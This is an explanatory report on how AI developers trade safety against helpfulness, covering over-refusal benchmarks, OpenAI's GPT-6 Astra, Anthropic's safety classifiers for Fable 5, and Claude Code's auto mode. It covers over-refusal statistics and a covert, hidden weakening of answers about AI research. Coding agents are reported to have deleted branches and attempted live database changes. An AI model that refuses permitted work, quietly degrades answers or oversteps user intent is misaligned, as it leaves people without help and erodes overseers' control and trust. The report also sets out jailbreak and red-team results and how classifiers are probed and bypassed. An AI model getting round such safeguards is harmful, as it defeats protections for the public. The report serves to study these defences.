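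The remaining unsafe answers were also less severe. Yuan and colleagues tested o3 and GPT-5 on 620 prompts related to biological risks, then had a model grade how harmful each unsafe answer was, without giving it OpenAI's policy. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The controlled experiment showed a shift in the same direction, but its safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, which would fit a reward that tolerates mild violations.

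### Early tests of over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten prompts that sound risky but are harmless, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, most of them minimal edits of the safe ones, to catch models that answer everything. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A small Mistral model refused almost none, but it also complied with extremely unsafe prompts. Adding safety instructions reduced its unsafe answers but raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to individual words.

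By the following year *XSTest* had become too easy for the best models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones that still looked risky, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. *OR-Bench* also includes 600 harmful prompts.

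Across 32 models, the rank correlation between rejecting harmful prompts and rejecting harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The safest models were mostly the ones that refused the most harmless requests. Part of this correlation follows from the design, because both scores count refusals, so a model that refuses more readily in general scores higher on both. Some of the hard prompts may also be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of their supposedly safe prompts, or about 1,450, could be mislabelled, and selecting for refusals would tend to concentrate these in the hard set.

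### Does the relation still hold?

Recent tests disagree about whether safer models still refuse more harmless requests. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated fresh prompts so that models could not have seen them in training. They counted any safe response to a harmful prompt as a success, whether or not it was a refusal. Their results include these:

| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
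|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 0.0% |

For the 14 models in Deniz and colleagues' main results, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal is 0.78, not far below the figure from *OR-Bench*. They selected prompts that separate models well, so their percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

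Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such relation in 21 open models, with a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful answers. On *OR-Bench*, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and answered 11.7% of harmful ones unsafely, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both. Many of these models are small and old, and several gave almost no harmful answers, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Two language models graded the responses, and their grades often differed on which answers were harmful but matched well on refusals.

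*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Across 72 models, there was no significant correlation between unsafe actions and over-refusal. But within families of related models that were already fairly safe, the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions. As with filters, models that are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones make fewer errors of both kinds, so comparing good and bad models can hide the trade-off. For example, GPT-5 beats Phi-4 on both of Deniz and colleagues' measures, and Claude 4.5 beats GPT-4o. The trade-off reappears when a developer makes a model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

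All these tests can miss the inconsistency that o3 showed. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most over-refusal tests evaluate each prompt separately. These tests therefore cannot detect a model that answers a question in one wording and refuses it in another.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after delaying parts of the work to strengthen its safeguards, and claims that the model improves both sides of the trade-off. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. On difficult prompts based on real conversations, Astra handled harmful requests more safely and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless warnings.

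In biology, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was one-sided:

| Biology test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to severe prompts | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe answers to dual-use prompts | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Astra refused twice as many harmless biology prompts as GPT-5.6 Sol, though far fewer than GPT-5.5. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested the models with safeguards in place and also found that refusals of harmless requests rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2%. SecureBio counts any response that does not substantively answer the question as a refusal, including overly vague answers.

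The trade-off is probably still worthwhile. In OpenAI's test, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra prevents 55 unsafe answers per 1,000 severe prompts and adds 11 refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. If an unsafe answer does 10,000 times as much damage as a needless refusal, the switch prevents more harm than it causes as long as more than about one biology request in 50,000 is severe. The public benefits from the added safety, but the extra refusals fall on biologists with ordinary questions.

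Astra is also harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built the prompts to defeat earlier models, which exaggerates the gap. A model can also score well by refusing too much. OpenAI says GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, may resist jailbreaks partly because it tends to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

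### Stricter limits for high-risk accounts

OpenAI trained Astra so that the range of requests it refuses can be adjusted. For accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, a stricter setting rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard policy allows. A similar setting for biology restricts Astra's answers on a wider range of dual-use questions.

The probability that a request is harmful depends on who sends it as well as on its wording. Suppose the operator should block any request with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful. It should allow a question with a 0.002% chance, but block the same question from an account whose requests are 20 times as likely to be harmful, because the chance is then 0.04%. An operator that set the same limits for everyone would either trust suspicious users too much or restrict everyone else. By the same reasoning, OpenAI loosens limits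 for verified researchers, whose requests are less likely to be harmful.

When monitoring systems outside the model detect risky behavior, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits together, automated systems and sometimes people review the account. OpenAI can then tighten the limits, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that one person's behavior doesn't have to affect the others.

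People whose accounts OpenAI flags by mistake get less help than they should. A security researcher's normal work can look like preparation for an attack, and OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.977 for the stricter biology setting but not how often that setting refuses needlessly. Standard over-refusal tests would not detect these mistaken restrictions either, because their prompts come without an account history.

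### Objections to partial answers

An attacker might combine several permitted answers into something harmful. OpenAI includes this in its threat model for cybersecurity, where a user could spread the steps over several sessions, accounts and products. Refusal training has the same weakness, since a user can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, and o3 gave exact values to anyone who worded the request well. OpenAI also argues that someone developing a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, which gives its account monitoring more chances to detect them. That argument is weaker for people who use several accounts or several companies' models. The 2025 experiments graded each response separately, so they did not measure how much a patient attacker could assemble from many responses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for a more cautious design, which keeps the refusal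 and improves only the explanation and alternatives around it.

Users may also fail to notice what a partial answer leaves out. A refusal is obvious, but a student could mistake a deliberately general explanation for the most detailed one the model can give. GPT-5's answer about fireworks avoided this by listing what it would not provide. The training encourages such openness by counting clear reasons for a refusal toward helpfulness, but the published grading scale has no separate score for admitting an omission, which OpenAI could easily add.

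The last worry is that graders reward vague or cautious-sounding answers. A vague answer breaks no rules, so it gets full marks for safety and can still earn some for helpfulness. The human reviewers preferred safe completions, which is good evidence that the models did not simply become evasive. Rewarding a harmful answer because it sounds cautious would be more dangerous. Deniz and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-3-27B sometimes opened with an ethical disclaimer and then supplied the harmful content in full. A grader that gave credit for the disclaimer would train models to produce more of these answers.

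## Anthropic's safety classifiers, from the 2025 prototype to Claude Fable 5

Safe-completion training changes the model itself. For the most serious risks, Anthropic adds safety classifiers, which can block an answer the model would otherwise give. The early versions covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in their final form they caused very little disruption for ordinary users. In June 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to most of biology and much of cybersecurity for Claude Fable 5, which caused far more disruption.

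### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains these classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what to block and what to allow. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the rules on chemical weapons block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers make more examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising these, then train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and repeat the process.

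The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the request, and the other rescored the answer after each token and cut it off if the score passed a threshold, so users could still read answers as the model wrote them.

The paper's main results on the system's safety and its drawbacks come from different versions. The safety result comes from a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question in a field, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

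The figures for refusals and computing power come from a later version with smaller classifiers, many more rules about harmless content, and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone. Sharma and colleagues tested this version only with automated attacks, and it blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

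Even in this early work, a broader filter refused more traffic. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full set of weapons rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the rate with the chemical rules. The chemical version also raised refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

### A cheap probe and a larger classifier

Most of the added computation came from running other language models over every conversation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced it by checking traffic in two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed, scores every exchange. If the score is high, a larger classifier built from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the request and answer together. Seeing both helps because an answer can look harmless without the question.

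At each token, the probe calculates

*z* = **w** · **a** + *b*,

where **a** is the list of the model's internal activations, **w** is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. A higher *z* means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. In an example based on an open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier.

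Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that opening correctly. The researchers therefore average *z* over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to e raised to the power of that average. If three positions have averages of −2, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%, so the probe learns almost entirely from the position that looks most harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, which suits a system where a single false alarm can end an answer.

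The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This matters little in a two-stage system, because a flag from the probe only sends the exchange on for a closer look. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so a low score from the classifier can offset a high one from the probe.

Anthropic measured the result in December 2025 with a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Out of every million exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe would send about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system would block about 500. Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others:

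| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

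The 3.5% is not comparable with the 23.7% from 2025, because it is a share of the computing power that the previous classifiers used, whereas the 23.7% is a share of what the unguarded model uses. If the previous classifiers still added 23.7%, the new system would add about 0.8% to the computing power needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The saving is therefore larger than a fall from 23.7% to 3.5%.

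Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but this overstates the improvement because the two figures measure different things. The first is extra refusals per conversation in a small sample, and the second is blocked queries in a month of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for a version of the older design, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that. Two predecessors that took fewer resources to build refuse slightly less than the new system.

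It is also less certain that the new system is safer than the old one. Attackers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert attackers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attacks can also make the model less capable. Two methods aimed at the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

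By early 2026, a narrow filter against weapons of mass destruction added about 1% to computing costs and blocked one exchange in 2,000. Few other safeguards have measured computing costs and block rates this low.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much broader filter. It released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, only to vetted users. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

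Anthropic said its old, narrow biology filter was no longer enough because well-resourced groups might seek help with research that looks legitimate, and because the new model was better at practical science, including a task in predicting how virus shells assemble. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such groups. It also says that the model falls short of the company's highest biological risk threshold, but that this decision was much less clear than for earlier models.

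The new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. In Anthropic's apps, users saw a notice when Claude Opus 4.8 had answered instead. In the API, which developers use to build products on a model, a blocked request returned only a reason for the refusal unless the developer had set up the fallback.

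The safety margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch, and most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. Even so, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is up to 100 times the narrow filter's 0.05%, but the rates are not strictly comparable because a session can contain many requests.

This strictness greatly reduced misuse, at least in Anthropic's tests. An automated attacker, given up to 400 turns and allowed to start again when blocked, got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's code engine into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8.

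The evidence from human attackers is weaker. At the launch, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of outside testing that found no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, most of that testing targeted Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, while the private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours. With about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack. Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and planned to fix weaknesses quickly as they were found.

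The launch also reduced privacy. Anthropic began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to help detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some outside evaluators responded by withholding their private test questions, so the public learned less about the model.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

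Anthropic later published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to tell apart. Anthropic sorts requests by whether they offer more to attackers or to defenders:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, stealing data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
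| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Most of the safety margin lies in the low-risk category, which Anthropic would prefer to allow. The classifier blocks requests in this category unless they look very clearly safe, which makes it more likely to also catch similar high-risk requests.

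Professionals lose the most in the high-risk category. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with the client's permission, to find its weaknesses. This work looks the same as a real attack, and a classifier cannot reliably determine from the text who is asking or who gave permission, so Anthropic blocks these requests from everyone. It recommends Opus 4.8 for such work, through a program that verifies security professionals.

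Security researchers complained that the filters also caught requests far outside these categories. Tokenfeed reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, saw Fable 5 reject requests that were only "tangentially cyber related", such as reading a blog post. It also reports that the model rejected requests for secure code, although Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, also thought the launch safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". These individual accounts do not establish how common the problem was, but they are consistent with Anthropic's admission that the filters were stricter than ideal.

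Whether the classifiers block Fable 5 from finding a software flaw depends on whether other models can find it. If many available models can, so can attackers, and blocking Fable 5 only hinders the people who would fix the flaw. A block may keep the flaw from attackers if only Fable 5 can find it. This is a sensible way to estimate how much harm a block prevents, but a classifier has to predict how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. What should be blocked also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

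### The hidden limits on AI research

At launch, users could see when three of the filters had triggered, but not the fourth. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), described hidden limits on requests about building frontier AI, such as designing AI chips or systems for training large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic listed three possible methods: rewriting the user's prompt, adding a "steering vector" that shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, and retraining a small number of parameters. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

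Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could ship it sooner and with very few false positives.

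The protest began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from open-source developers and from safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the project.

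The critics had a good case against the secrecy, and the 0.03% figure doesn't measure the harm it could do. Someone who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question or switch to another model, but someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days on bad code or decide that a sound idea doesn't work. Secrecy reduced the number of false positives but made each one much more harmful. It also affected people whose requests were never touched, because anyone doing similar work had to wonder whether a poor answer had been deliberately weakened.

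Anthropic apologized on 10 June, one day after the launch, and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had revised the system card, and flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The speed of the change suggests that secrecy had saved Anthropic some engineering work but was not essential.

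Anthropic made the limits visible, but that did not address the objection to having them. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research while denying that use to others, which would concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Anthropic's worry about less careful competitors may be sincere, but this filter also protects its business. Its estimate of the harm this filter prevents therefore deserves less trust than its estimate for biology, where blocking requests loses it customers.

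### The export-control suspension

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Tom's Hardware reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic objected immediately. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the company called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known.

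Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the bypass was not very dangerous. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. If so, attackers gained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get from other models, and blocking the behavior prevented almost no harm.

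These results call for caution because Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its model back on the market. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in the report, so the same method might have uncovered harder ones. British testers had made progress toward a universal jailbreak before the launch, so the government may reasonably have asked what else the safeguards would miss. But the government's own experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

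The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic's other models had stayed available, so in effect every Fable 5 session fell back to a weaker model. With steady traffic, a filter that triggers in 5% of sessions would take 380 days to affect as many sessions. Subscribers also lost most of a free trial that was supposed to include Fable 5 in their plans for two weeks, until 22 June. They got three or four days of it, then another week in July when Fable 5 could use at most half of their weekly allowance.

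Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this increase, but coding is one of the model's main uses, so even a small rise could affect many people.

The filter therefore burdens programmers to block behavior that, on Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. One argument for it is that, with a wider margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only requests that are probably harmless, and has to go much further to reach dangerous ones. But that is true of any widening, so it does not explain why this one was worth the inconvenience. The clearest benefit was that the government let the model return.

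### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

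The rating adds up scores for four qualities:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn of the technique.

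A jailbreak that provides no capability gain rates CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

Under this rule, the technique in the Amazon report would also be CJS-0 if weaker models could match everything it unlocked. A government using the scale would then have had little reason to remove Fable 5 from the market, but it would first have needed to compare the model with others on the same task. That test takes days at most, and Anthropic completed it only during the suspension.

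The scale also has weaknesses. A zero for capability gain is reliable only if testers choose the right models and test them fairly, and a developer has an interest in finding that its competitors' models can do the same. Adding the scores can also understate the danger of a narrow technique that reveals one devastating flaw, though Anthropic allows assessors to raise a rating in such cases, but never to lower it. The framework was an early draft, and a rating by someone other than the affected developer would be more convincing.

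### Narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity filter but loosened the biology filter. On 7 August, it replaced the launch version of the biology filter with one that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the team rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

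Patients, students and clinicians gained most. They could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

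The 85% is an average, like the 5% of sessions at launch, so a medical student might stop seeing fallbacks altogether while a virologist sees as many as before. Biologists had already objected to such filters on earlier models. Anthropic still restricts work such as protein design, where Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of the harmless prompts in *RefusalBench*.

Anthropic defends these restrictions with examples of useful research that overlaps with dangerous work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A malicious group could present its project as similar research, and US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programs. However, the filter can also hinder useful research, as it would have hindered the development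 of captopril.

It is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one. Anthropic says the new version is better at separating harmless from dual-use questions and still "generally" triggers on dangerous content, but does not say how many dangerous requests either version misses. The launch version blocked nearly all biology requests, so it probably missed very few dangerous ones, and almost any narrower filter would miss slightly more.

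### A broad filter now or a better one later

Anthropic's main defense of the broad filter is that the alternative was to delay the whole model by "weeks or months" while it refined the safeguards. The better biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, which supports this estimate. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until then, users would have lost the 40 days the model was available during that period. The delay might have been even longer, because stored traffic from real users helps Anthropic find false positives.

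Launching Fable 5 with the broad filter left almost nobody worse off than a delay would have. A biologist who would have used Opus 4.8 for everything during a delay could now use Fable 5 for everything except biology, where they still had Opus 4.8. The exceptions are people harmed by misuse that the filters failed to stop, a risk that a delay would have avoided for a time. Anthropic also had an interest in launching early, because it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before.

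The biologists and security researchers were comparing the launch with a third option, a release with narrower filters, which Anthropic did not address in its argument about delay. Whether narrower filters would have been safe enough depends on how many more dangerous requests they would have let through, and how much more the responses would have helped an attacker than Opus 4.8 could. For minor software flaws, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests the responses would have helped hardly any more. In biology, the concern raised in the system card about well-resourced groups makes the broad filter easier to defend.

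A second worry is that a temporary filter will become permanent once most customers stop noticing it. Anthropic fixed most of the everyday biology problem within two months, but professional biologists still had to wait, and ordinary programmers saw more false alarms in July than in June.

### How many blocked requests were harmful?

Anthropic reports how often its filters trigger but not how many of the blocked requests were harmful, which is the figure that would help most to settle these disputes.

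Under the blocking rule, a filter that blocks *N* harmless requests for every harmful one is worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than *N* times as bad as a needless block. For Fable 5, both are measured by comparing its answer with the one Opus would give. If 50,000 of a million sessions fall back, with one request per session, and 50 of those requests are harmful, *N* is 999. A missed harm must then be about 1,000 times as bad as a needless fallback, which is easy to believe for biological weapons. If only one of the 50,000 is harmful, a missed harm must be about 50,000 times as bad, which is still plausible for a biological weapon but not for a minor software flaw.

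In its announcements, Anthropic also does not report how many harmful requests get through in real use, how many more coding requests the July classifier blocks, what share of the original fallbacks concerned biology, or how much computing power Fable 5's classifiers use. The classifiers probably use little computing power, because the cybersecurity filter uses the same design of a probe followed by a larger classifier. Without the biology share, outsiders cannot work out how much the August update reduced fallbacks overall.

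Some of these numbers are hard to obtain, because a missed request leaves no flag and a skilled attacker's question looks innocent. The harmful share of blocked requests is easier to estimate, because Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic and reviewers could label a random sample of the blocks. If they checked 1,000 and found nothing harmful, the true share would very likely be below 0.3%, and *N* would be at least about 330. Separate samples for biology, hacking and routine coding would show which filter most needs narrowing.

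## Human approval and automated approval in Claude Code

The classifiers on Fable 5 screen for users who want to do harm, but a coding agent can also do harm while carrying out an innocent request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Agents at Anthropic have misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a project's code, and have attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) attributes these incidents to "overeager" models, which try to help but go beyond what the user wanted.

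Claude Code's original safeguard was human approval. By default, it paused before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and waited for the user to agree. The user could stop a mistake before it happened, but, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, could not start a large task and walk away.

### Approval fatigue

People who see hundreds of similar prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of active terminal users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough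 to allow almost anything.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Most commands are safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine. Independent studies give better evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

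The prompts also gave people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

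### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. A classifier takes over most of the decisions that users had been making:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review and undo them later.
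3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast check. A language model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast check flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed.
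6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running with no user to ask, it stops.

The classifier has strict instructions about consent. "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and an agent told to "cancel my job" should not guess from a similar name which job the user meant.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the output of earlier commands, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate filter screens that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious. This design makes the classifier harder to manipulate, but it also withholds useful facts, such as who owns a job that the agent is trying to cancel.

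### Fewer false blocks, more missed dangers

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
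| Fast check, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Whether the slower check is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 100 in a million checked actions are dangerous. The slower check then prevents about 81,000 false blocks but lets through about 10 additional dangerous actions. By the blocking rule, this is worthwhile unless a missed danger is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false block.

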